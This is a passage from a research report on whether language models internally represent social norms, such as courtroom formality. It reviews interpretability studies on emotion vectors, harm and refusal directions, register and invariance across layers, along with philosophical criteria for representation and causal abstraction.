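A third test compares two prompts in which a user's marriage has been going either "really hard" or "really good" lately, followed by the same sentence about an anniversary party. Early layers differ at "hard" and "good" but hardly at all in the shared text. In late layers, the "happy" vector differs through the shared text, and the difference is pronounced at the colon before the reply. Similarly, if a text describes one person as calm and another as upset, a later "her" referring to the calm person produces little activation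 in early layers, but "calm" rises in later ones.

#### How much could word associations explain?

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) challenges part of this evidence by repeating the story method with static word vectors, which are the same wherever a word occurs. An average of such vectors has no information about how the words combine, but it was enough to identify a story's emotion, even on new topics and when the story never named the emotion. The original study's example for "desperate" shows why. It describes a man who is facing arrest, has lost his job and has been left by his wife, and many of those words often occur near "desperate" in ordinary text. The replication used new stories, because the originals are not public, so it tests the method and not Claude itself.

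This seriously weakens the argument from unnamed emotions. It also weakens the party example, since an average over the whole prompt would include "hard" or "good" and carry that word forward. The dose and negation results are harder to explain as averages. In an average, "not" contributes the same amount whichever emotion follows it. The researchers subtracted the mean from the emotion vectors, so the vectors sum to zero, and a fixed contribution from "not" could lower some emotions only by raising others. But in the later layers, the emotion that drops is the one the user has denied.

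The emotion vectors also affect what the model does. Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between pairs of activities and converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector at an activity's description raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. This shows that later layers use the vectors, but not how earlier layers build them.

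#### The search for a persistent state

A variable representing a courtroom setting might stay active throughout a hearing. The researchers looked for a similarly persistent emotional state, one that reflects how a character feels at every token, even when the character is talking about something else. They wrote dialogues in which a character expressed an emotion, hid it, or had no occasion to show it, and trained a single classifier on all of them to choose among 15 emotions. Its accuracy was 39 percent when the conversation was on a neutral topic and between 71 and 83 percent in the other conditions, compared with 6.7 percent for guessing.

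Sofroniew and colleagues then ran the classifier over ordinary documents. The passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content, and the activations were very low. They concluded that the classifier had probably learned quirks of their dialogues. They suggest that if a persistent state exists, it is either nonlinear or implicit in the keys and values at earlier tokens, from which attention can retrieve it when needed.

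If the model retrieves the courtroom setting only when it becomes relevant, a probe for a courtroom variable may find nothing at a neutral word in the middle of the hearing, even though the model will still reply formally. The choice of token can matter a lot. In the emotion study, readings at the colon before the reply correlated at 0.87 with the emotion in the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message.

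### Harm and refusal

Refusal is closer to a norm because developers train models to decline harmful requests, so a particular kind of situation calls for a particular response. The evidence of composition is also better for refusal, because researchers have intervened on the earlier variables.

Researchers used a simplified stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, to trace the connections between its features. The model will write an advertisement for bleach or for ammonia but declines to write one for cleaning with both, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. When a user asks how to make a weapon, features for the weapon and for "make" combine to activate a group of features for dangerous requests. These, together with features for a user-assistant conversation, activate more general features for harmful requests, which promote the refusal.

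The researchers also traced the weights backwards from a general harmful-request feature and found features for particular kinds of harm, which respond mostly in ordinary text and not specifically in conversations. Many specific features therefore feed into one general feature, which is the kind of structure a context variable requires. However, the traced connections explain only part of the behaviour, and the researchers often needed interventions far stronger than the features' normal activity to get an effect.

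Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the link between harm and refusal in two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they found the features with the most effect on refusal. They treated the features that appeared in all seven categories as refusal features. The rest were specific to some categories and seemed to encode the harm itself. When the researchers suppressed these harm features, the activity of the refusal features fell by 48 percent in Gemma and 51 percent in Llama. Suppressing random sets of features that were a hundred times larger reduced it by 5 percent in Gemma and 19 percent in Llama.

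So the first group feeds the second. The paper's examples suggest that the influential harm features tend to activate on the harmful word itself, so they look a lot like cue detectors. If that holds generally, this is the closest published parallel to cues feeding a shared variable, with an intervention to support it. The result doesn't show how the model handles a harmful request that contains no such word.

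#### A situation and a response

In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether they will refuse it. They compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. At the last instruction token, harmful requests cluster together whether or not the model goes on to refuse them, while at the last formatting token, requests cluster by whether the model will refuse.

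They then showed that the harmfulness and refusal directions have different causal effects. They gave the model a request and asked whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For a request about baking a cake, the model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No", which is itself a kind of refusal word. The harmfulness direction changes how the model classifies the request, while the refusal direction pushes directly towards words of refusal. The cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

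Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found the same separation across layers and languages in Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer model for English and Indian languages. Translation is an extreme form of cue swap, since it replaces nearly all the original words. A probe identified which of six languages a prompt was in with 99.6 percent accuracy at layer 1, but only 40 percent at layer 11 (chance is 17 percent). In the same middle layers, the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts was nearly identical across languages, with cosines of 0.90 between English and the Indian languages and 0.95 among the Indian languages.

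The change that accompanies an actual refusal appeared later than the harm direction and was nearly perpendicular to it. To test whether the two are connected, Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at layer 10. Adding it in a single pass through the network made refusal words more likely for about two layers, and then the effect faded. When they added it at every step of the reply, the model refused 65 percent of the harmful requests that it otherwise answered, and 4 percent of harmless ones. A random direction of the same size produced refusals about 13 percent of the time.

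This is causal evidence that the shared variable drives refusal, but it does so partly through text the model generates. Sarvam-30B writes out its reasoning before it answers, largely in English-script tokens even when the prompt is in an Indian language. The harm direction is present in the prompt, before any of that reasoning. Later steps may well depend on cues in the model's own written reasoning, so an account of composition based only on layers would be incomplete.

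#### A broad representation with a narrow link

Even a well-formed representation may have little influence on what a model does. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, identified a three-dimensional space of moral content in the open model OLMo-3. For pairs of matched requests, he copied progressively larger parts of this space from the model's run on one request into its run on the other. The more he copied, the more the model's moral judgments shifted to match, but the effect on its refusals levelled off at what a single direction for harm could produce. About three quarters of the causal input to refusal lay outside the moral space.

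The moral space was essentially complete by the end of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later training rotated it once by about 40 degrees. The refusal direction, by contrast, had only a weak precursor, with a cosine of 0.155. This fits a hypothesis from the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku that separate concepts of harm form in pretraining and later training combines them to produce refusal.

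The causal result comes from 42 pairs of requests in one model. The pattern did not hold in a Llama model, where refusal depended on broader moral content.

### Later layers are not always more abstract

Most results so far are consistent with earlier layers representing words and later layers representing situations. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, tested a very strict form of cue swap, in which two inputs share a rule but no words. For example, "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow the pattern ABBA. The researchers trained a probe to recognise such patterns in one vocabulary and tested it in the other. The probe was most accurate in the middle layers, where it also became harder to recover which word had appeared.

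A list of cues can't explain this transfer, because no cue occurs in both vocabularies. However, the patterns are much simpler than norms. An attention head can detect a repetition by comparing each word with the earlier ones, without any information about what the words mean, whereas "plaintiff" and "counsel" share no such formal property.

The study also provides weaker evidence of composition than it first appears to. Zhang and colleagues score attention heads as "composition-oriented" from statistical dependencies between the strengths of their outputs over time. Removing high-scoring heads hurt reasoning more than removing random heads, but this did not test whether the high-scoring heads turn the words into the pattern. The evidence about the patterns themselves is limited to order and invariance.

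*Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (Bogdan, 2025) gives the best reason not to assume that deeper layers are more abstract. Bogdan trained probes on short texts in Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers. Properties of single objects, such as whether an apple is edible, were clearest in layers 2 to 7. Relations between two objects, such as a church and an organ, followed in layers 8 to 12, and analogies among four objects in layers 10 to 15. The hardest analogy test required detecting that "a seed and a tree" does not match "a chicken and an egg", although each pair makes sense by itself.

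So far, these results fit the expected hierarchy. Bogdan then added about a hundred words of filler after the short text and probed the last word of the filler. The same narrow information, whether two objects go together, was still there but had moved to deeper layers. The filler increased the distance the information had to travel without making it more abstract. Likewise, a courtroom state that appears late in a long prompt could be a simple record that "plaintiff" occurred near the beginning.

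In the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B, relations and analogies peaked twice, around layers 12 to 16 and again around layers 25 to 33, with a marked dip between. Bogdan suggests that abstraction rises and falls, or that large models run several hierarchies in parallel. His experiments used only probes, so they don't show whether composition occurs. They do show that one cannot infer how abstract a state is from its layer number.

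The last layers give further reason for caution, because the model has to return to specific words to produce text. In Sarvam-30B, the probe for language recovered to 96 percent by the last layer. Word overlap also still affects hidden states in deep layers.

### Formality and register

Studies of register, the level of formality that a setting calls for, come closest to norms of output style. Only a few look inside models, and none of those discussed here traces how a register variable arises from cues. *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, which examined only outputs, found that without any stated setting, models write about as formally as they do for news or school. Some of the formality in a courtroom reply may therefore be the default rather than a response to "Your Honor" or the courtroom.

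The layer-by-layer results point to different depths, in part because they measure different things. *It's How You Ask* (2026) compared 1,034 pairs of prompts with phrasing associated with women or with men, and patched hidden states from one prompt in each pair into the other. In a 28-layer model, patching layers 0, 3, 4, 6 and 7 had the largest effects on the next word. This causal result about wording is compatible with either explanation of norm-following, because changing the wording in an early layer also changes whatever later layers compute from it.

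*Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) reports the opposite location for literary style, with the strongest single neurons in layer 18 and little in layers 0 to 15. But 27,122 of the 32,768 neurons examined in layers 16 to 23 distinguished the styles with statistical significance, and the average effect was only about a tenth of a standard deviation. This looks more like weak sensitivity to style across most neurons in those layers than a distinct component that represents it.

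Japanese honorifics are a better test, because the relationship between speaker and listener determines which verb forms are appropriate. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (Braun, 2026) tested TinySwallow-1.5B, a 28-layer model, on scenarios such as a junior employee addressing a client's senior manager. At the end of the prompt, before the model had produced any honorific, a probe at layer 15 identified the register the scenario called for with 96 percent accuracy. When the input included the continuation, a probe separated polite from plain wording perfectly by layer 3.

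Wording comes early and the demands of the situation later, as expected, but this isn't composition. Braun did no patching and used only 56 items. A second, simpler probe did almost as well but peaked at layer 27, so the figure of 15 shouldn't be given much weight. The scenarios also use words like "client" to indicate the relationship, and those words could serve as cues.

In the behavioural results, the model changed its preferred continuation with the scenario on 93 percent of items, but it preferred the correct continuation in only 55 percent of cases under one type of scenario and 34 percent under the other. It seems to detect the change in relationship without reliably choosing the form that fits. In the terms used here, that would be a context variable poorly linked to the norm.

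Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, designed their study to exclude the simplest word cues. They collected sentences in English, Hebrew and Russian in which the same word occurs literally and as slang, such as "fire" for a blaze in London and "fire" for an excellent film. They recorded the sparse autoencoder features of Gemma 2 9B at that word and ranked them by how much more often they were active in slang. Because the word is the same in both uses, a feature that separates them has to draw on the surrounding text. That text may contain other informal words, and the two uses also differ in topic and mood, as the researchers acknowledge.

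Most of the top features were specific to one language. Of the hundred highest-ranked features in each language, 9 at layer 9 and 10 at layer 20 appeared in all three lists. Shuffled labels gave fewer than one shared feature on average and never more than 7. The shared features also pointed in more similar directions at layer 20, with an average cosine of 0.15, compared with 0.07 at layer 9. So the model has a small set of shared features and many more language-specific detectors, which is roughly what we would expect from a mixture of cues and a context variable.

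Adding the core's average direction during generation made completions less formal in all three languages and in six others not used to find it, including Japanese and Amharic. The completions used each language's own informal expressions instead of translated English slang, which suggests that the direction does more than promote a fixed set of words. An automated judge scored the formality, and its scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.62).

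It is not known whether the features at layer 9 feed those at layer 20. Steering worked slightly better at layer 9 than at layer 20 in the three source languages, even though the core is less coherent at layer 9, so the layer 20 set is not simply an improved version of the layer 9 set. Suppressing the language-specific features at layer 9 and measuring the shared ones at layer 20 would directly test whether the shared features are built from the language-specific ones, much as Yeo and colleagues did for harm and refusal.

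## How abstract a state must be to count as representing a norm

A model feature that responds to both "plaintiff" and "claimant" is more abstract than a detector for one word, but few people would say that it represents a courtroom norm. Philosophers and interpretability researchers have no agreed scale for such cases, so this report proposes the five grades below. Each grade has a test that a less abstract state should fail.

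| Grade | What the state tracks | Courtroom test |
|---|---|---|
| Word | one word or fixed phrase | It is active at "plaintiff" and at nothing else. |
| Synonyms | words with the same meaning | It stays active when "claimant" replaces "plaintiff". |
| Topic or genre | legal text of any kind | It is active in a passage about bailiffs and verdicts that mentions no plaintiff. |
| Situation | the fact that someone is speaking in a court | It is active for "the woman who decides today whether I keep my house", but not for the chili cook-off joke or an article on courtroom architecture. |
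| Norm | what a court calls for | It separates a lawyer who calls the judge "mate" from one who speaks properly, and it extends to a kind of tribunal that the training text never described. |

At the situation grade, a state has to respond to a hearing even without the usual words, and not respond to those words when there is no hearing. Researchers checked a similar pair of properties in a feature of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz report that it was active for phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF", in several languages and even for images, and that its strongest activations occurred only when the bridge appeared in the input. But a landmark feature should respond to any mention of its landmark, whereas a courtroom state must not respond to a mere mention of a hearing, so a feature as good as the one for the bridge might still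 reach only the topic grade.

Tests that translate the prompt have the same limitation. The harm direction in Sarvam-30B stayed nearly the same across languages, which rules out a detector for particular words, but a translated prompt keeps its topic, so the direction could still be tracking topic. The two Tylenol prompts given to Claude Sonnet 4.5 are more informative because they share a topic and nearly every word, and differ only in whether the user is in danger.

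The violation test also has a confound. "Mate" is rare in court transcripts, so a state that responds to it may track only the word's improbability. A researcher could separate improbability from norm violation by comparing common violations with rare but proper conduct. For example, lawyers in television dramas often interrupt the judge, while a witness's courteous and complete answer about an octopus would be proper but rare. A state that tracks norms of courtroom speech should respond to the interruption but not to the witness's answer.

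### "This is a court" and "be formal"

Up to the situation grade, the scale ranks states by which differences they ignore. The norm grade also requires a link between a situation and what it calls for, which a context variable doesn't contain. For example, "this is a court" is a fact about the setting, and a model writing a courtroom parody may use that fact to choose slang for the judge.

To test whether a state represents a court setting or a need for formality, one can keep the setting and change how formal people need to be. For example, the judge might open the hearing by asking everyone to drop the titles and talk normally. A state that represents the court setting should stay active, whereas one that represents a need for formality should switch off.

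A network may follow a norm without having any state that represents it. In the toy network, a weight of 0.8 links the court variable z to formality. A probe can't find this weight, because it is the same for every prompt and probes can only find things that vary between prompts. The network follows the norm reliably, but it never has an activation with the content "in court, be formal".

Philosophers have argued about this kind of case since the 1970s. In a 1977 essay, Daniel Dennett reported a programmer's criticism of a rival chess program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing the program's queen around the board. But nothing in the program meant "I should get my queen out early".

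Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, points out that quite different programs would fit this description. One contains an instruction to deploy the queen early. When it runs, the program represents the state of the game, because it stores and consults the positions of the pieces, but it only executes the instruction. According to Cummins, it no more represents the instruction than a rubber band represents the rule to stretch when pulled. The toy network is a close parallel, with z as the state of the game and 0.8 as the instruction.

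A system can also carry information in the order of its operations. Cummins imagines a fault-finding program that checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. While it checks the capacitors, it carries the information that the power is fine, although nothing in its memory records this. In a language model, a block that can become active only after earlier layers have ruled out fiction would likewise carry the information "this is not fiction".

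The information may instead be largely in the environment. Directions such as "two lefts, a right" lead to a particular house only because of how the streets run, and a chess program's queen may come out early because good opponents keep forcing it out. Similarly, a model might be formal in courtroom settings without representing any norm, because it matches the register of the message it receives. People who write from a courtroom usually write formally, so the replies would be formal too, without any state or weight that concerns courts. If so, the model would reply casually to a casually worded account of a real hearing.

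Whether a model represents a rule or only executes it affects which mistakes it makes. Cummins compares a novice, who believes that an unplugged appliance won't start and has to infer from this what to do, with an expert who just checks the plug. The expert is faster, but the novice has a belief to reason from. Similarly, a model that only links courts to the use of titles has no basis for making an exception when a tribunal prefers first names. If it represents that titles are meant to show respect, it could work out the exception.

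Language models complicate the comparison because most of them can recite courtroom etiquette when asked. Cummins notes that knowing a rule does not guarantee being able to execute it, or vice versa. So a model's good summary of the etiquette is weak evidence about what makes its own replies formal.

#### One norm or many habits

A link in the weights is not a representation in Cummins's usage, but it can be a norm representation under the definition used here, which covers structures as well as states. Including such links requires a way to distinguish one norm from several separate habits, such as using titles, avoiding slang and writing long sentences.

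Gareth Evans and Martin Davies worked on the same problem for knowledge of language. Evans (1981) imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker has memorised 100 separate meanings. The other has learned twenty words and a way to combine them. Both understand the same sentences, so their behaviour doesn't show which of them memorised the meanings. Evans proposed that a speaker tacitly knows the meaning of a name if a single state explains their understanding of all ten sentences that contain it. Damage to that state would remove all ten at once, whereas the memoriser could lose them one at a time. In the 1980s, Davies generalised this into a requirement that the causal structure in the speaker mirror the structure of the theory we attribute to them.

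The requirement applies well to networks because researchers can damage them deliberately. If disabling one component makes the titles disappear, the slang return and the sentences shorten, in both trials and appeals, the model tacitly has one norm. The model has a set of habits that resembles a norm in ordinary prompts if each effect can disappear separately.

Evans did not think that this kind of tacit knowledge was belief, because a belief can serve many projects and such a state serves only one. This limit matters for the scale because a link that shapes only the model's own replies could pass Davies's test and still be useless for judging how somebody else speaks. The model would then fail the violation test.

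### Information, use and error

Researchers need criteria for saying that a state represents anything, whether the candidate is a court variable or something closer to a norm. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) turns three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept into experiments. The state must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

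#### Does the state carry the information?

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* attributes a strict view to Fred Dretske. On this view, a state carries the information that there is a court only if the probability of a court is 1, given the state and suitable background conditions.

 A state that was ever active at the chili joke would fail. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) also notes, other theorists use more general conditions based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Harding does this too, with the quantity

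I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where Z is the property, h is the hidden state, and H is uncertainty in bits. If half of the prompts are set in a court, H(Z) is 1 bit. The expected loss of a probe can't be lower than H(Z | h), the uncertainty that remains once the hidden state is known. A probe with a loss of 0.2 bits therefore shows that the hidden states carry at least 0.8 bits about whether there is a court.

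A word detector easily meets this condition on ordinary text, but it may fail on other prompts. If a researcher balances the prompts so that "plaintiff" is equally common inside and outside courts, a detector for the word carries no information about courts, while a state at the situation grade still carries most of its information. The test prompts therefore limit how high a grade a successful probe can support.

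#### Does the model use it?

To test whether a model uses its information about a property, Harding proposes an intervention that reduces this information for every probe that could plausibly resemble how later layers read it. The intervention should barely change the predictions of probes for other properties. If the output then gets worse in a way that relates to the property, the model was using the information.

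Harding illustrates this with a model that continues "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99 percent and "are" 1 percent. If the intervention removes information about singular and plural, each should end up at about 50 percent. A shift to 99 percent "was" would be no evidence, even if it made the output worse. In the courtroom, removing the information should make "Yes, Your Honor" and "yeah" about equally likely. If the model switches to "Yes, Madam President", the reply is as formal as before, and the intervention has probably changed the model's information about which office the listener holds.

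It is harder to leave everything else unchanged, because an intervention that removes "court" will often remove "text about law" as well. Harding allows that when two properties go together in the training data and no intervention can separate them, it may be indeterminate which of them the state represents. If hearings and legal vocabulary hardly ever appeared apart in a model's training text, its courtroom state could well be indeterminate in this way.

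#### Can it be wrong?

To test for error, the researcher instead moves the state towards the truth and checks whether the output improves. Harding's example is a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the state to represent the word as a noun should make the model more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

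In the toy network, the test separates two failures that look alike in the network's behavior. At the chili joke, z is already 0, which is correct, and the slight stiffness comes through the direct route. In the hearing without legal words, z is also 0 but should be 1. Setting it to 1 makes the reply formal, so in this case z does misrepresent the situation.

If a state were active at the joke, whether that was an error would depend on what the state is for, as it does for the brain area that responds to outlets that look like faces. In Nicholas Shea's theory, as Harding summarises it, what a state is for depends on a task function, a robust behaviour that learning or selection has stabilised. A state represents courts if its correlation with courts helps explain how the system performs that function. Beckmann and Queloz cite an argument that training is a form of selection and so gives a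 model's internal states functions of this kind.

However, Harding observes that current models go through several training stages with different objectives. Friends who call each other "Your Honor" often reply in mock-formal prose, so a court state that becomes active at the joke may be correct for a model trained to predict text. After the same model is trained as an assistant, that activation may be a mistake. A researcher who reports an error therefore has to specify the task.

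*Representation in large language models* (2025) uses similar conditions for information and use but drops the one for error. It argues that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything, so a test for whether something is a representation need not include them. Dropping the error condition may not matter much for a court variable. We have a stronger reason to keep it for norms, because without it a researcher could describe every failure to follow a norm as success at following some stranger norm.

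Misrepresentation is also different from violation. A lawyer who says "mate" violates the norm, but the model's state is wrong only if it represents the remark as proper.

The same conditions can apply to a representation of what a situation calls for. A researcher could train a probe for "formality needed" on trials, funerals and job interviews, with parties and chats as the contrast, and test it on a state banquet and on the court where the judge has asked for plain speech. Removing the information the probe finds should make the replies less formal in all the formal settings. If the model keeps using titles in the plain-speaking court, correcting the state should make it stop. A variable that only tracked whether the setting was a court would fail these tests, even if it tracked courts perfectly.

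### Causal abstraction and the triviality objection

A norm usually involves several variables, and causal abstraction can test them together. The researcher writes down a simple causal model of the behaviour, then checks whether interventions on the network have the effects that the causal model predicts. In the courtroom example, let C stand for "this is a court", J for "this is a joke or fiction" and F for "reply formally", with the rule that F is true when C is true and J is false.

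Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the requirement as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

L is the network, H is the simple model, and i is an intervention on the network. The map τ translates states of the network into values of C, J and F, and ω translates interventions. The equation requires that intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the simple model.

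Researchers use a form of activation patching, copying the part of a hidden state that is supposed to hold C from one prompt into another. If they copy it from a trial into a chat, the simple model predicts a formal reply. If they copy it into a joke, it predicts that the reply stays informal, because J still blocks the rule. A direction that merely promotes formal prose would make both replies formal, so the second prediction would fail. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct.

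Variables such as C need not correspond to particular neurons. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that learned to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The natural procedure is to check whether each pair matches and then compare the results. Researchers could not find these intermediate results in any set of neurons, but found them after rotating the coordinates of a layer. So the method must allow some freedom in how variables are mapped to the network.

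Too much freedom makes it empty. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued, against early theories of computation, that with loose enough mappings physical systems implement computations trivially. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a stronger result for neural networks. If the mapping can be any invertible function on each layer, then any algorithm matches any network that meets five conditions:

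- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- every layer keeps different inputs distinct;
- every output remains reachable from every layer;
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues also drop the last condition in their experiments. In one task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply "Juana". The algorithm for this task has one intermediate variable, the order of the names. Using flexible non-linear mappings, they matched the algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

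A random network keeps different prompts distinct, so its hidden state contains the whole prompt in scrambled form. A powerful mapping can unscramble it, compute the variable, and produce a hidden state that leads to the required output. The analyst then attributes to the network a computation that the mapping performs. With such a mapping, an analyst could appear to find a courtroom norm in a model that was never trained on text.

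#### Replies to the objection

One reply is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations, for which the theorem does not hold. In a model with 410 million parameters, the accuracy of linear mappings roughly followed the model's progress on the mango task, while an eight-layer non-linear mapping was nearly perfect even before the model was trained. But this restriction is justified only if models encode the relevant variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model, although there are examples in small recurrent networks. Sutter and colleagues think the evidence for non-linear encoding is stronger. They also found that linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even linear mappings may learn part of the task.

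A better reply, which doesn't depend on how models encode things, is to require that the mapping generalise. When Sutter and colleagues fitted the non-linear mapping on some names and tested it on others, it failed. Geiger and colleagues make generalisation central. They accept that a network implements an algorithm under any mapping that satisfies the equation, since the mapping in principle gives control over the network, but they deny that every such implementation explains much. If a child solves the pairs task with shapes and faces by the natural procedure, we expect the child to solve it with arrows too. A mapping supports predictions of this kind only if it uses the states the network uses to process new inputs.

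They illustrate the difference with a small circuit that computes the final answer in one step from all four objects. It also computes whether the first pair matches, but never uses the result. Under a free enough mapping, this circuit implements the procedure of checking each pair and comparing the results, but every intervention on the unused value requires rewriting another part of the circuit. A language model could similarly have a variable for court settings that it never uses, while legal words trigger formal prose directly. Saying that such a model follows a norm about courts would be true in the minimal sense, but it would mislead anyone who used it to predict the model's behavior in a hearing without legal words.

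Generalisation has to mean more than success on new inputs of the same kind, though, since Sutter and colleagues' mappings often achieved that. For the courtroom, one would have to fit the mapping on stock prompts and test it on hearings without the usual words, or on unfamiliar tribunals. Trying the same kind of mapping on an untrained copy of the model would also take little effort. If it does just as well there, its success on the trained model is no evidence that training produced a norm.

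### Fixed, graded and purpose-dependent thresholds

None of this settles where representation of a norm begins. One option is a fixed threshold, such as requiring a state to reach the norm grade and meet all of Harding's conditions. The best argument for this is that claims should be able to fail, and "the model represents the norm" will be true of almost any model if researchers can choose the threshold after seeing the results. Generalisation also offers a principled place to set the threshold. According to Geiger and colleagues, Shea (2007) argued that we are justified in attributing representations only when they play a pivotal role in how a system generalises, which would exclude states that work only for familiar wording.

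But generalisation is a matter of degree. A state might extend to an employment tribunal but not to a village council that settles land disputes, and placing the threshold between them would be arbitrary. A strict threshold would also imply that many people don't represent the norm, since they wouldn't know how to address a village council either.

A graded notion avoids this by counting a state that handles nine kinds of hearing out of ten as closer to representing the norm than one that handles three. Numerical measures of invariance can make the comparison more precise. The graded notion also suits models in which different mechanisms do different parts of a task. Beckmann and Queloz recommend asking which mechanisms perform a given task in a model and how high they reach in a hierarchy that runs from concepts, through facts about the current state of the world, to principles that unify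 many facts. A court variable would belong in one of the first two tiers, and a compact rule for how to speak in formal settings would be a candidate for the highest.

A state can come close to representing a norm in some respects and not in others. One state may be almost perfectly invariant but barely affect the reply, while another has a large effect but responds to half the jokes. Nothing determines which of these is closer to a norm representation, so a single score would hide how they differ. Degrees of representation are also easy to confuse with degrees of evidence. Harding says that support for a representational claim comes in degrees, meaning that experiments approximate an ideal test more or less well. A test can therefore give weak evidence that a model has a norm without suggesting that the norm itself is weak.

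Harding holds that the threshold depends on our explanatory interests, and Geiger and colleagues likewise hold that good explanations fit the goals of the people who use them. Someone who wants to know why a model writes formal replies to standard court transcripts may need only a state at the topic grade. Someone who plans to use the same model in a new kind of tribunal needs evidence for the norm grade, because the topic state gives no reason to expect the right behaviour there. A single threshold would be too strict for the first purpose or too lenient for the second.

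The purpose-dependent threshold seems the most defensible of the three, as long as researchers state the purpose and choose the tests before they look at the results. The threshold is then fixed for that purpose. Readers could still mistake a claim established for a modest purpose for a more ambitious one, and researchers could disagree about whether the same model represents a norm while agreeing about every experiment. "The model has a court variable that affects its formality and survives the removal of legal vocabulary, but we have not tested violations or new tribunals" is longer than "the model represents the norm", but readers can tell from it which predictions are safe to make.

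## How to measure invariance by degrees across layers

A measure of invariance has to check both that a hidden state barely moves when only the wording changes and that it moves clearly when the situation changes. Without the second condition, a state with the same value for every prompt would count as invariant, because it would stay the same under every cue swap, even though it represents nothing. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong, 2026) includes both conditions in its definition. If x₁ and x₂ are paraphrases and x₃ has a different meaning, a layer's state Φ must satisfy Φ(x₁) ≈ Φ(x₂) and Φ(x₁) ≉ Φ(x₃).

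*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports that the hidden states of paraphrases start out dissimilar and become more alike with depth, plausibly because the layers combine different words into the same meaning. This counts as growing invariance only if texts with different meanings don't become alike at the same rate.

A layer can meet both conditions to varying degrees. Researchers can measure these degrees in at least four ways, which can give conflicting results for the same model.

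### Comparing distances between texts

The simplest method compares three texts. Rizwan and colleagues take an anchor, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that shares the anchor's words but not its meaning. One anchor is "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake." The paraphrase reorders the sentence, and in the distractor the child looks at the spoon and holds the cupcake. A layer passes if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor:

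success rate at layer ℓ = share of triplets with d(a, p) < min[d(a, q), d(p, q)]

Here a, p and q are the vectors for the anchor, the paraphrase and the distractor, each scaled to length one, and d is the distance between two of them. Each text's vector is either the average of the hidden states at all its tokens or the hidden state at its last token.

A constant state scores zero, because no distance is smaller than any other. Three vectors placed at random would pass 33 percent of the time, not 50. A layer that records only words should score well below chance.

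Rizwan and colleagues ran the test on 125,000 triplets of factual statements and 4,752 sets of image captions. Word overlap caused errors in every layer, though fewer in later ones, and instruction tuning helped mainly in the second half of the network. Two further models, trained specifically to place texts with similar meanings together, were almost perfect on the factual statements, where the distractor names a different person or place. They still performed poorly on captions that differ only in an attribute or a relation, such as whether a motorcycle is parked inside or outside a building.

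The middle layers, at about 40 to 60 percent of the models' depth, were the weakest. They confused shared words with shared meaning the most, and their performance on several standard tests of sentence meaning dipped or stalled.

Rizwan and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to recover a token's identity from its hidden state. The probe's accuracy was high in the earliest layers, fell to a low around the middle, partly recovered, and dropped again near the output. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reports a simpler pattern in 25 models, where word identity is prominent early and weakens with depth, while inflection stays readable throughout. The two studies used different models, so the late recovery may not be general. But meaning and word identity were both hard to read in the middle layers, which counts against the idea that a layer gains meaning as it loses words.

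#### Why a low success rate can mislead

The success rate describes the whole hidden state, while a context variable may occupy one direction among thousands. Suppose completely rewording a text adds 10 to its squared distance from the anchor, and moving it from a court to a chat adds 1. The paraphrase is then at 10, while a distractor that changes the situation and only a few words might be at 3, with 2 from the words and 1 from the situation. The layer fails the triplet because the distractor is closer, even though the layer separates courts from chats perfectly along one direction. A later layer that uses only that direction would be unaffected by the wording.

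The choice of distractors also matters. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) reports that, on ordinary web text, two models' patterns of distances correlated at about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences but only about 0.10 among the closest neighbours. A courtroom test that contrasts hearings only with recipes could likewise give a high score to a layer that fails to distinguish a hearing from a mediation session.

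### Finding the directions that ignore wording

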